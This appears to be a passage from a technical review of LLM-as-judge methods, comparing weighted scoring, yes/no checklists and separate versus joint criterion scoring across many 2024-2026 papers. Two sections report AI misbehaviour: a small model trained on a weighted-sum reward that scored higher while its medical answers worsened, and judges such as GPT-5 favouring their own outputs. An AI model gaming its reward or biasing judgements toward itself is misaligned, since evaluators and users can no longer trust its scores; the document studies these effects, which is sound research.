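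Li and colleagues acknowledge that few of the differences were significant in a single run because the datasets are small. After they repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, 13 of the 16 differences were significant at the 5% level. But repeated runs on the same questions mainly measure how stable a judge is, and are weak evidence that the gain would hold on new questions.

The two cases with no gain were Llama 2 and Mistral on FairEval. Li and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the dataset in training, since it came out before they did. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the two models agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, and a judge that had memorised the answers should have done better.

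### Gains on clear preferences, losses on ties

The 39.6% in the abstract is a relative improvement by GPT-4 on FairEval. Its agreement rose from 42.4% to 59.1% on the pairs where people had a preference, but only from 46.3% to 51.3% on all pairs. The percentages for GPT-4 correspond to the following numbers of matching verdicts:

| Dataset | People had a preference: direct | DnA-Eval | People called a tie: direct | DnA-Eval |
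|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | 28 of 66 | 39 of 66 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| InstruSum | 36 of 90 | 52 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MT-Bench | 224 of 301 | 236 of 301 | 47 of 99 | 25 of 99 |

With DnA-Eval, GPT-4 agreed with people on 12 more of the MT-Bench pairs where they had a preference, and on 22 fewer of those they called ties. Li and colleagues think GPT-4 noticed subtle differences that people had missed, which they call a superhuman ability. A simpler explanation is that two whole-number scores are often equal, whereas two weighted sums of six scores rarely are. DnA-Eval therefore breaks most ties whether or not the judge has noticed a real difference.

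Tie-breaking could also account for part of the gain on FairEval. Picking a winner at random for every pair would match about 33 of the 66 preferences, 5 more than the direct judge matched and 6 fewer than DnA-Eval. Treating totals within a small margin of each other, such as 0.2 points, as a tie would be one way to check this.

### Does the calculator help?

Li and colleagues also gave the model its own scores on each criterion and asked it for an overall score for each response (last column of the main table). Merging the scores with a calculator worked better in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers conclude that language models are bad at the arithmetic of merging.

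The test changed more than the arithmetic, though. A model that merges scores by itself can weight the criteria in any way, and it can give both responses the same round number. On InstruSum, Mistral's merged scores matched 8 of the 10 ties but only 3 of the 90 preferences. Mistral must have given equal totals to most pairs, which is a different problem from adding incorrectly. For GPT-4, using the calculator improved results by only 1.6 to 2.5 points on three datasets and lowered them by 1.5 on MT-Bench.

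Li and colleagues do not report a test of the calculator with equal weights, so we cannot tell from their results how much the weights contributed.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini's judgements to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program added up fixed weights, such as 1.0 for an "essential" criterion and 0.3 for an "optional" one. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second version produced the better model overall, but its judge didn't score the criteria separately, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the merging rule either.

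### What people thought of the criteria and weights

A judge can write sensible criteria without being able to apply them. Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the models' proposed criteria on 50 examples from each dataset, with three workers per example. All four models scored at least 4.6 out of 5 for relevance, clarity and comprehensiveness. GPT-3.5 had the highest rating for relevance, 4.95, yet it agreed with people on only 33.5% of LLMBar pairs.

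More criteria tended to raise agreement, but not consistently. GPT-4's agreement on InstruSum fell.

The weights varied sensibly with the task. On average, GPT-4 gave accuracy 29.4% and creativity 6.4% for maths questions, compared with 17.7% and 19.9% for writing. Its average weights for writing were all between 14.0% and 20.2%, so the weighted sum was usually close to an equally weighted one. Llama 2's average weights for roleplay added up to 144%, although the prompt required 100%. The excess is harmless because the calculator applies the same weights to both responses.

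Li and colleagues compared the models' weights with people's by ranking the criteria by weight and measuring how far apart the rankings were. On MT-Bench and LLMBar, the models generally differed more from people than two people differed from each other. On InstruSum, three of the four models were closer to people than two people were to each other. They did not similarly check the scores, which are the part of the method most likely to go wrong if the criteria are already good.

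### Three merging rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a judge has scored two responses from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Completeness | 5 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 12 | 11 |
| Weighted sum (60%, 20%, 20%) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Minimum accuracy of 3 | Fails | Passes |

In a plain sum, a point of accuracy counts as much as a point of clarity or completeness. Response A scores three points lower than response B on accuracy but four points higher on clarity and completeness combined, so A wins. With weights of 60% for accuracy and 20% each for clarity and completeness, a point of accuracy counts three times as much as a point of either, and B wins.

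The exact weight matters more than it may seem. If accuracy has weight w and the other criteria share the rest equally, A's lead is

2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w,

so B wins if w is above 40%. Equal weights put w at 33%. A model might plausibly give accuracy 35% for one question and 45% for a similar one, which would reverse the verdict on identical scores.

Both kinds of sum let a response make up for poor accuracy with other qualities. Even when accuracy counts for 60%, A scores 3.2 and beats a response that scores 3 on everything, although A may contain serious errors. A minimum accuracy score would rule A out regardless of its other scores. This makes sense when the error is a wrong drug dose, but much less when it is a wrong opening time in a travel post.

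A minimum treats an accuracy of 3 the same as an accuracy of 5, so it needs another rule to rank the responses that pass. It also needs a fallback if none pass. A small scoring error near the threshold can change the result. If the judge had given A one more point for accuracy, A would have passed and then won the plain sum by 13 to 11. The weighted sum would still have favoured B, by 4.2 to 3.8.

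### Later tests of weights

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compared model-assigned weights with equal weights, a test that DnA-Eval lacked. They generated the criteria the same way in both cases. With GPT-4o as the judge, model-assigned weights raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.4% on 350 JudgeBench pairs, and from 71.2% to 72.6% on PPE, a benchmark with about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The gains with Llama 3.1 405B were almost the same. The PPE result is better evidence because PPE is much larger and uses people's votes.

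They also reduced the weights of criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together, to avoid counting the same quality twice. This added another 0.9 to 1.3 points. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with the criteria and the verdicts on them held fixed, and found no consistent benefit. Reducing the weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another, compared with using weights assigned by the model. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy before merging lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

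Weights assigned by a model thus seem to add one or two points over equal weights. Weights fitted to human ratings may add more, as in *EcomWriteBench* (2026), where they added 6.4 points in e-commerce writing.

A criterion's influence on the verdict depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between responses. Suppose the judge's accuracy scores for good and bad responses differ by one point on average, and its clarity scores by three. If accuracy has a weight of 60% and clarity 20%, each contributes 0.6 points to the difference in totals. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average gap between good and bad responses.

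The correction made the rankings worse, even though it was calculated from the true labels. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This is partly because stretching a small gap in the scores also magnifies their random errors. The right order depended on how many criteria each response met, not on human preferences.

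### Minimum requirements in practice

Sums can fail badly when a model learns to maximise them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with a weighted sum as its reward. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

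The researchers then grouped the criteria, gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Giving one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%, so requiring answers to meet every criterion in a group was not the only change that helped. Another language model did the scoring in all these tests. The problem may be smaller for a judge that compares answers from models not trained to exploit its criteria.

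Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, argue that decomposed scores are useful for sorting candidates but useless when summed. They first scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven criteria, including logic and factual support, and used the result as a training reward. The trained model did no better than one trained without these scores, and removing any one criterion made no clear difference.

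They then had a 7-billion-parameter judge choose between candidate answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the majority answer was the default. The judge's preferred answer could replace it only if that answer appeared word for word in the evidence and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, a newly generated answer could replace both if it appeared there word for word. For the school maths problems in GSM8K, a model worked out a new answer, which replaced the majority answer if it passed a check.

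| Test | Majority answer | Judge chooses freely | Restricted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 questions | 55.8% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| HotpotQA, 300 questions | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA, 30 further questions | 6 correct | 3 correct | 8 correct |

The restricted judge's advantage over the free one was not significant at the 5% level in any of these tests. Only the last test used HotpotQA questions that Zhang and colleagues had set aside until they fixed the rule, and with 30 questions its result depends on very few answers. All the candidates came from models trained with a single random seed.

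The design doesn't support their conclusion about decomposed scores either. The training reward that failed already included minimum requirements for logic and factual support, so it was not a simple sum. The selection rule that worked uses a text search and newly generated answers instead of the seven scores, and the new answers alone could explain the improvement in maths. Zhang and colleagues also measured correct answers rather than agreement with people, so their results offer little evidence about which merging rule is best for open-ended responses.

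## Checklists of yes/no questions

Branch-Solve-Merge and DnA-Eval both ask the judge to rate each criterion on a scale. A sum of ratings can't be better than the ratings, and two judges may rate the same response 3 and 4 for clarity. Many later schemes therefore ask only yes/no questions. A judge has less room for interpretation when asked "Does the post name at least two places to visit?" about a travel post than when asked to rate its level of detail from 1 to 5.

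In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe two problems with rating scales. A quality such as coherence covers several things, which judges may weigh differently, and there is no clear boundary between neighbouring points on the scale. Yes/no questions avoid both problems but lose information about degree. In the invented scores for the two Hawaii posts, post A got 5 for must-see sights and post B got 3, yet both might get a "yes" for describing such sights. Lee and colleagues expect this loss to matter more for long texts, where one half can be good and the other poor.

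The usual merging rule is the share of questions with a "yes", so 15 out of 20 gives a score of 0.75.

### TICK and BinEval

*Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes TICK, a scheme by Cook and colleagues in which a model turns the user's instruction into a checklist and can also use it to improve its own answers. For the Hawaii post, the questions might be whether the text is a blog post, whether it describes cultural experiences and whether it covers must-see sights. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library that combines several checklist methods, reports that its checklists align with human judgements on two datasets, but this alone doesn't show any advantage over direct judging.

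BinEval writes one checklist for a whole task, such as summarising articles, and uses it for every response. Cho, Chawla and colleagues introduced it in *Ask, Don’t Judge* (2026). The technical blog NotesByLex sets out the steps in its summary, *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*. A model first restates the task prompt as a list of explicit requirements. It then breaks each requirement into yes/no questions and groups these by quality, such as coherence or fluency. The judge answers each question independently. The score for each quality is the share of its questions answered "yes", and the overall score is the share across all questions. A program can convert this to another scale, such as 1 to 5, where 0.75 becomes 4.

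The main test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. With Claude as the judge, BinEval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.563 with the human ratings. BinEval did better than all the other methods on coherence, consistency and fluency. G-Eval, a form of direct judging in which the model gives each quality a single score from 1 to 5, did better on relevance.

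The G-Eval results came from GPT-4, however, so the comparison changes the model as well as the method. On this dataset, G-Eval's average correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 when Lee and colleagues ran it with 12 different models. Another of BinEval's baselines, UniEval, uses a much older type of model, T5, and asks it one yes/no question per quality. The amount of computation also differed, since BinEval answers many questions where G-Eval gives one score.

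BinEval can also rewrite its prompts after comparing its answers with human ratings. This raised the correlation for fluency by 0.119 but did not help with relevance. NotesByLex suggests that broad qualities like relevance do not divide neatly into independent checks. If so, checklists should work better for finding factual errors in a travel post than for judging whether it is enjoyable to read.

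### CheckEval

In CheckEval, people choose the aspects of each quality and write the first questions. GPT-4o then adds variations and more specific questions, and filters out those that overlap or don't fit. Lee and colleagues had people choose the aspects because models tended to confuse one quality with another, such as coherence with fluency. The finished list has about 25 questions per quality, all weighted equally.

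The CheckEval paper compares its method with G-Eval and SEEval, which has the judge explain its rating before giving it. All three methods used the same 12 models as judges. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval for six of the judges.

| Judge | G-Eval | SEEval | CheckEval |
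|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

CheckEval beat G-Eval with every judge, but the three judges that did best with G-Eval gained only 0.01 to 0.03. This would be expected if much of the benefit comes from averaging out noise. CheckEval's finer scale may also have helped. G-Eval can give only five different scores, so many summaries tie, whereas CheckEval's 25 questions allow 26. By Kendall's tau, CheckEval beat G-Eval with nine judges, tied with one and lost with two.

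The direct judges did not see the 25 questions, and G-Eval could write at most 20 tokens, compared with 200 per call for CheckEval, so the comparison did not control for instructions or computation. An appendix examines a larger budget for the baseline. Scoring all 1,600 summaries with CheckEval cost about $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini, $22 with GPT-4o and $66 with GPT-4 Turbo.

The questions that GPT-4o added to those written by people contributed little. Removing them lowered the average correlation on SummEval only from 0.48 to 0.46.

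Lee and colleagues also asked three people to fill in the checklist for 20 summaries. The three people's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings, and three large models' scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.73 with the three people's scores. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the models answered the questions much as people would, and that part of the remaining gap comes from the checklist itself, so a better judge would not close that part.

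### RocketEval

Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, divide the work between two models. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each request, and a small, cheap model answers them one at a time. The score for each question isn't a plain yes or no but

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P is the probability that the small model gives to each answer. If it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, p is 0.75. The average over all questions is the response's score, so an uncertain answer moves it less than a confident one.

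The test used the human votes from MT-Bench, with ties included. Human voters agreed with each other on 64.7% of the comparisons, and GPT-4o as a direct judge agreed with them on 66.6%. The judges in the table are from 2024.

| Judge | Direct, with analysis | Direct, score only | Six fixed questions | GPT-4o's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 57.8% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 51.4% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
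| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 25.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 22.5% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The fixed questions covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. They are a useful control because they have the same yes/no format but without criteria written for each request. With Llama 3 8B, the fixed checklist did worse than direct judging and GPT-4o's checklist did much better, so most of the gain must come from the content of the questions.

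The checklist questions contain some of GPT-4o's knowledge. In one example, the user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, and a checklist question asks whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". The small judge therefore doesn't have to work out the date. The direct judge had no such help, so the judges in the MT-Bench comparison differed in their instructions as well as their computation. A fairer test would show the direct judge GPT-4o's questions and ask for one overall score. Wei and colleagues also did not report how well GPT-4o judges with its own checklist, which would show whether a strong judge benefits.

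Some of the gain comes from fewer ties. Wei and colleagues treat two scores less than 0.1 apart as a tie. A judge that gave every response the same score would match only the votes for a tie, which are about 21% of the total by the earlier estimate. Several small models matched about that share. Tossing a coin for each pair would match about 39%. Gemma 2 2B's 57.9% is well above this, so most of its improvement is real. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than a coin toss even with GPT-4o's questions.

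A second version of RocketEval fits the question weights to existing labels. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement for only 5 of the 13 small judges.

The method is cheap because the judge is a small model. On WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, GPT-4o wrote the questions once for $2.87. Evaluating 1,000 models with Llama 3 8B would cost about $71 in total, compared with $3,400 for direct judging with GPT-4o. Direct judging with the small model would presumably be even cheaper.

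### Newer judges and fairer comparisons

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) came closer to giving both methods the same instructions. They collected 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese and had three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4, score 16 models. GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 12.9 yes/no questions per conversation. The direct judge also read a checklist for guidance, but gave a single score from 1 to 10. Both methods needed only one call per response because the checklist judge answered all its questions at once.

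The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models when they scored directly, but to 14 when they answered yes/no questions. The researchers conclude that decomposing the judgement matters more than the choice of judge. However, the judges' direct rankings already had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, so most disagreements were about models ranked close together. The experiment also measures only agreement between judges, which can be perfect even when the rankings are wrong, for example if all three judges simply counted words.

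Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed 35% of the questions, including those that all models passed or all models failed, those with unstable verdicts, and those that the worst model passed while the two best failed. After this, the three judges agreed on all 16 ranks. But the filters used the same models and judges as the test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new models.

The average gap between neighbouring models also grew by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, which the researchers describe as greater discriminative power. Most of this increase may come from dividing by fewer questions. If the models all passed or all failed each removed question, the differences in their number of "yes" answers would stay the same while the number of questions fell from 12,920 to 8,408, which alone would widen the gaps by 54%.

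Checklists do less well when tested against known preferences. *SESSE* (2026) builds its questions from a judge's past mistakes, and the judge answers each with "A", "B" or "not applicable". On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better answer is known, capable judges using SESSE did not perform significantly differently from direct judges that reasoned step by step. SESSE used about 282 model calls per pair. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve evaluation.

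### How splitting a requirement changes its weight

Suppose the request for a Hawaii post asks for a lively style, must-see sights and cultural experiences. A model might write one question for each:

| Question | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the style lively? | Yes | No |
| Does the post describe must-see sights? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the post describe cultural experiences? | No | Yes |
| Score | 2/3 | 2/3 |

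The posts tie. Suppose the model splits the last question into three: does the post name a cultural experience, does it describe what happened there, and does it explain what the custom means? Post A fails all three and post B passes them, so B wins by 4/5 to 2/5. If the model had split the style question instead, A could have won by the same margin.

A requirement with n of the N questions gets a weight of n/N, so the weight of culture rose from 33% to 60% without anyone deciding that it should matter more than style. This is easy to miss because every question still counts equally. One remedy is to average the answers within each requirement and then average the requirements, which makes the posts tie again. BinEval's separate scores for each quality would allow this, but its overall score counts every question equally. *Prosa* has a similar problem because its total gives more weight to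 conversations with longer checklists.

Questions that depend on each other have the same effect. In an engineering example from Wei and colleagues, one of seven questions is whether the response uses the right radius for a cylinder, and another is whether it reaches the stress value calculated from that radius. A response with the wrong radius therefore loses two points, and probably a third for a later step. When Wei and colleagues fitted the weights to labels, the radius question's weight fell from the default of 0.143 to 0.069, while the stress question's rose to 0.272.

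### Judges still favour their own answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models favor their own answers even when the criteria are yes/no questions about plain facts. They had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge their own answers and each other's. For two of the datasets, a program could determine the correct verdicts. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems where each criterion is a test that the code must pass.

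The researchers looked only at criteria that a response had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from models in other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for other models prevents a generally lenient judge from appearing to favor its own responses.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The highest ratio was GPT-5's 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

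GPT-5's ratio of 20 means it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failed tests in other families' code, since the rate for its own code can't exceed 100%. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The code of strong models may also contain subtler errors, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but fell to 0 in the easiest.

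A model that misunderstood a programming problem when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it judges the code. Its code then gets too high a score, as it would if the model favoured its own work, but hiding who wrote the code would not fix this bias.

The criteria in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, are more subjective and can't be checked by a program. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 compared with how it treated other models, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The bias was strongest for criteria about topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and it was also larger for criteria that describe faults. Llama 4 Maverick did not favor itself. Because the reference comes from a panel of models, some of GPT-5's extra points could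 come from cases where GPT-5 was right and the panel was wrong.

The researchers also compared judging formats on IFEval with the open models, giving every format the same criteria. Yes/no verdicts and direct scoring had about the same amount of self-preference, and pairwise judging had much more. The lower self-preference seems to come from judging one response at a time. The experiment gives little support for Saha and colleagues' hope that scoring each criterion separately would reduce self-preference.

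A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced it, although this could remove the subjective criteria that matter for open-ended writing. Having the judge reason more did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

### Predicting the verdict from the question alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a criterion's wording is enough to predict the verdict. They had Qwen2.5 7B judge four models' answers to HealthBench questions against criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a small text classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

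The classifier was right 82.6% to 90.0% of the time, depending on which model had answered. A baseline that always predicts the more common verdict was right 78.3% to 89.4% of the time on the main HealthBench set. The classifier was more accurate than this baseline for two of the four models and less accurate for the other two. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" verdicts, is a better measure here. The classifier scored 80% to 88% on it, while the baseline scores 50% by definition, so the wording does predict the verdict much better than chance.

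The judge may still be taking the answers into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher could predict fairly well which exam questions most pupils will get wrong, even if the marking is perfect. HealthBench also includes criteria that describe faults, and any given fault is absent from most answers. This could explain why words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria with a "no" verdict. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the link between a criterion's wording and its verdict, and that they have not established a cause.

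The researchers ran two further tests to address this. In the first, a different model, Mistral 7B, wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it for each of 493 criteria. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. It passed 59% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, which is not much better than guessing. This is a serious weakness unless many of the answers didn't match their intended labels. That is possible because Mistral 7B is small and outdated, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

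The second test used the same answers but reversed the criteria. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's. In nearly all the other cases, the verdict was "no" both times, which can be correct. For example, if a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and the reversed version requires advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both.

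These results come from a single 7-billion-parameter judge from 2024 and may not apply to stronger judges. A more direct test would have people judge the same answers on the same criteria. If the wording predicted the judge's verdicts much better than people's, that would be good evidence that the judge relies too much on the wording.

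## Scoring criteria one at a time or all together

The checklist schemes above give the judge a list of criteria and also require a verdict on each one. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, tested these two changes separately. They work at T-Tech, a Russian company that runs its own language models for more than 200 internal applications, and they needed a judge to compare models on samples of the company's real requests. They used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

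### Four ways to use a checklist

For each summarisation or content generation request, a newer model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote a checklist covering instruction following, completeness, factual correctness and formatting. Many of the company's requests insert changing text into a fixed template. Tsymboi and colleagues call a criterion "objective" if it comes from the template and "subjective" if it comes from the changing text, so a "subjective" criterion may still concern a plain fact.

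DeepSeek-V3 then compared pairs of responses in four formats:

- In the direct comparison, it saw no criteria and named the better response.
- With the checklist as guidance, it read all the criteria but still gave only one verdict.
- In the third format, it marked both responses as pass or fail on every criterion, and a fixed rule picked the winner. A response that fails any objective criterion loses. The subjective criteria count only if neither response loses this way.
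- In the fourth format, it marked every criterion and then gave its own overall verdict in the same reply.

In the last two formats, the judge marked all the criteria in a single call. The experiment therefore tests whether scoring each criterion explicitly helps, but not whether scoring each one in a separate call helps.

Three annotators compared each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard. The judge received every pair in both orders, and the table gives Cohen's kappa averaged over three runs.

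| Format | Summarisation | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pass/fail, fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Pass/fail, then overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Using the best format for each task raised the average over both tasks from 0.57 to 0.72. Tsymboi and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, but judging by the averages, about two thirds were summaries. If each task had 100 pairs and chance agreement were one half, each kappa would have a standard error of 0.06 to 0.09. The gain of 0.30 on content generation would then be clearly real, but the gains of 0.07 and 0.06 from guidance could easily be due to chance.

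### Criteria, scoring and merging

If the gains from guidance are real, they come from the content of the checklist, because the judge still gave a single verdict. Some of that content may be knowledge that Kimi-K2.5 had and DeepSeek-V3 lacked. In the Branch-Solve-Merge experiment, LLaMA-2-70B gained nothing overall from criteria in a single call, but it had written those criteria itself.

Rewriting a rubric as a list of smaller criteria does not seem to help by itself. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five judges the same rubric either as written or as such a list, and asked for the usual scores. The list slightly lowered the judges' agreement with each other, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement).

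On T-Tech's two tasks, marking every criterion before the overall verdict raised kappa by 0.24 for content generation but lowered it by 0.10 for summarisation, compared with guidance alone. The reason is unclear. The marks also make the reply longer, so some of the gain on content generation could come from the extra computation.

The judge's own overall verdict beat the fixed rule on both tasks, by 0.05 and 0.09. In DnA-Eval, by contrast, merging scores with a calculator usually worked better than having the model merge them. But the calculator used a weighted sum, which is much less sensitive to errors than T-Tech's rule. Suppose a response meets eight objective criteria and the judge marks each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge will wrongly fail the response on at least one criterion in 34% of cases.

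The rule worked well when applied to the annotators' own marks for each criterion, reproducing their majority verdict with a kappa of 0.85 on summarisation and 0.87 on content generation. With only the objective criteria, kappa fell to 0.72 and 0.49. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the same people gave the marks and the overall verdicts and may have adjusted one to fit the other. Even so, they suggest that the weak point was DeepSeek-V3's marking, not the checklist or the rule.

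Tsymboi and colleagues chose the format with the highest kappa for each task, apparently using the same annotations on which they reported the result. The average of 0.72 is therefore somewhat inflated, since the highest of four noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance. If summaries made up two thirds of the pairs, using guidance for both tasks would have given an average of about 0.64, and using marks followed by an overall verdict would have given about 0.65. About half of the improvement over direct judging therefore depends on choosing a different format for each task, and only a test on new pairs could show whether those choices still work best.

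### Carry-over between criteria

The main argument for separate calls is that they should limit the halo effect, where the judgment on one criterion influences the next. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so if the judge has just written that a travel post fails on accuracy, that verdict is part of the input when it scores clarity. Separate calls leave out the earlier verdict, although a serious error in the post itself may still affect every score.

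Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect by having 12 models score student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli examined how strongly a judge's scores on different criteria correlated, beyond what essay quality explained. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved this excess correlation. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study's plan, so it is exploratory. Reducing carry-over may not bring a judge's scores closer to people's, because human markers show halo effects too.

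*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* directly tests whether scoring criteria separately improves agreement with people, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For student essays, scoring each criterion in its own call gave a higher Kendall's tau than scoring them together in 8 of 13 combinations of essay task and criterion with GPT-4o and 12 of 13 with Llama, but the gain never exceeded 0.06.

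In a joint call, no earlier verdict can influence the first criterion, so carry-over should harm only the later ones. The results fit this prediction. Average tau for the first criterion was almost the same whether the criteria were scored jointly or separately, while average tau for the later criteria was about 0.02 lower in the joint call.

The effect was much larger for instruction following. Experts had given each of 250 responses an overall rating and answered yes/no questions about each requirement. The judges either gave one overall score or answered the same questions, with the share of "yes" answers as the score. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and the experts' overall ratings.

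| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Questions in separate calls | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| All questions in one call | 0.34 | 0.18 |

When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they were heavily biased towards "yes". Asking each question in a separate call corrected much of this bias, but direct judging still agreed best with the experts. The researchers suggest that this is because the merging rule, which takes the share of "yes" answers, gives every requirement the same weight.

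### The same comparison with newer judges

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used much newer models to repeat the comparison of separate and joint calls. They mainly studied a type of cheap classifier that could replace language models as judges. Because these classifiers read a whole rubric at once, the researchers also ran the language models that way.

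The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all among their makers' faster and cheaper models. They scored 1,021 items from seven public datasets, which the researchers divided into nine panels. Each judge had to give 5,003 verdicts on single criteria, either with a separate call for each verdict or with one call per item. The criteria were worded the same way in both modes, and none came from the judges. People had already judged the same items.

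The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge scored all the criteria in one call. Accuracy is how often the judge's verdict or level exactly matched the human label.

| Panel | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
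| Dialogue turns (FED) | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

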